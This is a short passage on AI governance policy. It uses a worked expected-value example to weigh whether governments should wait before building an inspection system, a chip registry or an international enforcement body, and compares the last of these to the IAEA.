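Waiting is better when a government will soon learn something important and an agreement will probably still be possible then. Suppose the government can afford to build only one inspection system, which costs 10. The right design would be worth 30 and the wrong one nothing, and the government has a 60 per cent chance of choosing correctly today, so building now is worth 8 on average after subtracting the cost. In a year it will know which design is right, but an agreement may no longer be possible. If it is still possible, building the right system will be worth 20 after subtracting the cost. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of an agreement still being possible is above 40 per cent.

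It might be wise to wait before fixing a permanent limit on computing power or building an expensive facility around one untested device. Waiting makes less sense for a chip registry that both designs need, because the government would learn nothing useful about the registry in the meantime and the number of untracked chips would grow.

Founders should also consider waiting if the only body they can create now would give every member a veto over later changes or put the companies in charge of their own inspectors. Such a body could be harder to reform than to replace. But waiting makes sense only if they have a realistic chance of creating a better one later.

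Waiting for a disaster to create the political will, as some governments may prefer, would be risky even if the disaster left time to act. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed when inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, but governments that discovered a secret AI project might have to build an enforcement body from scratch while the race continued.
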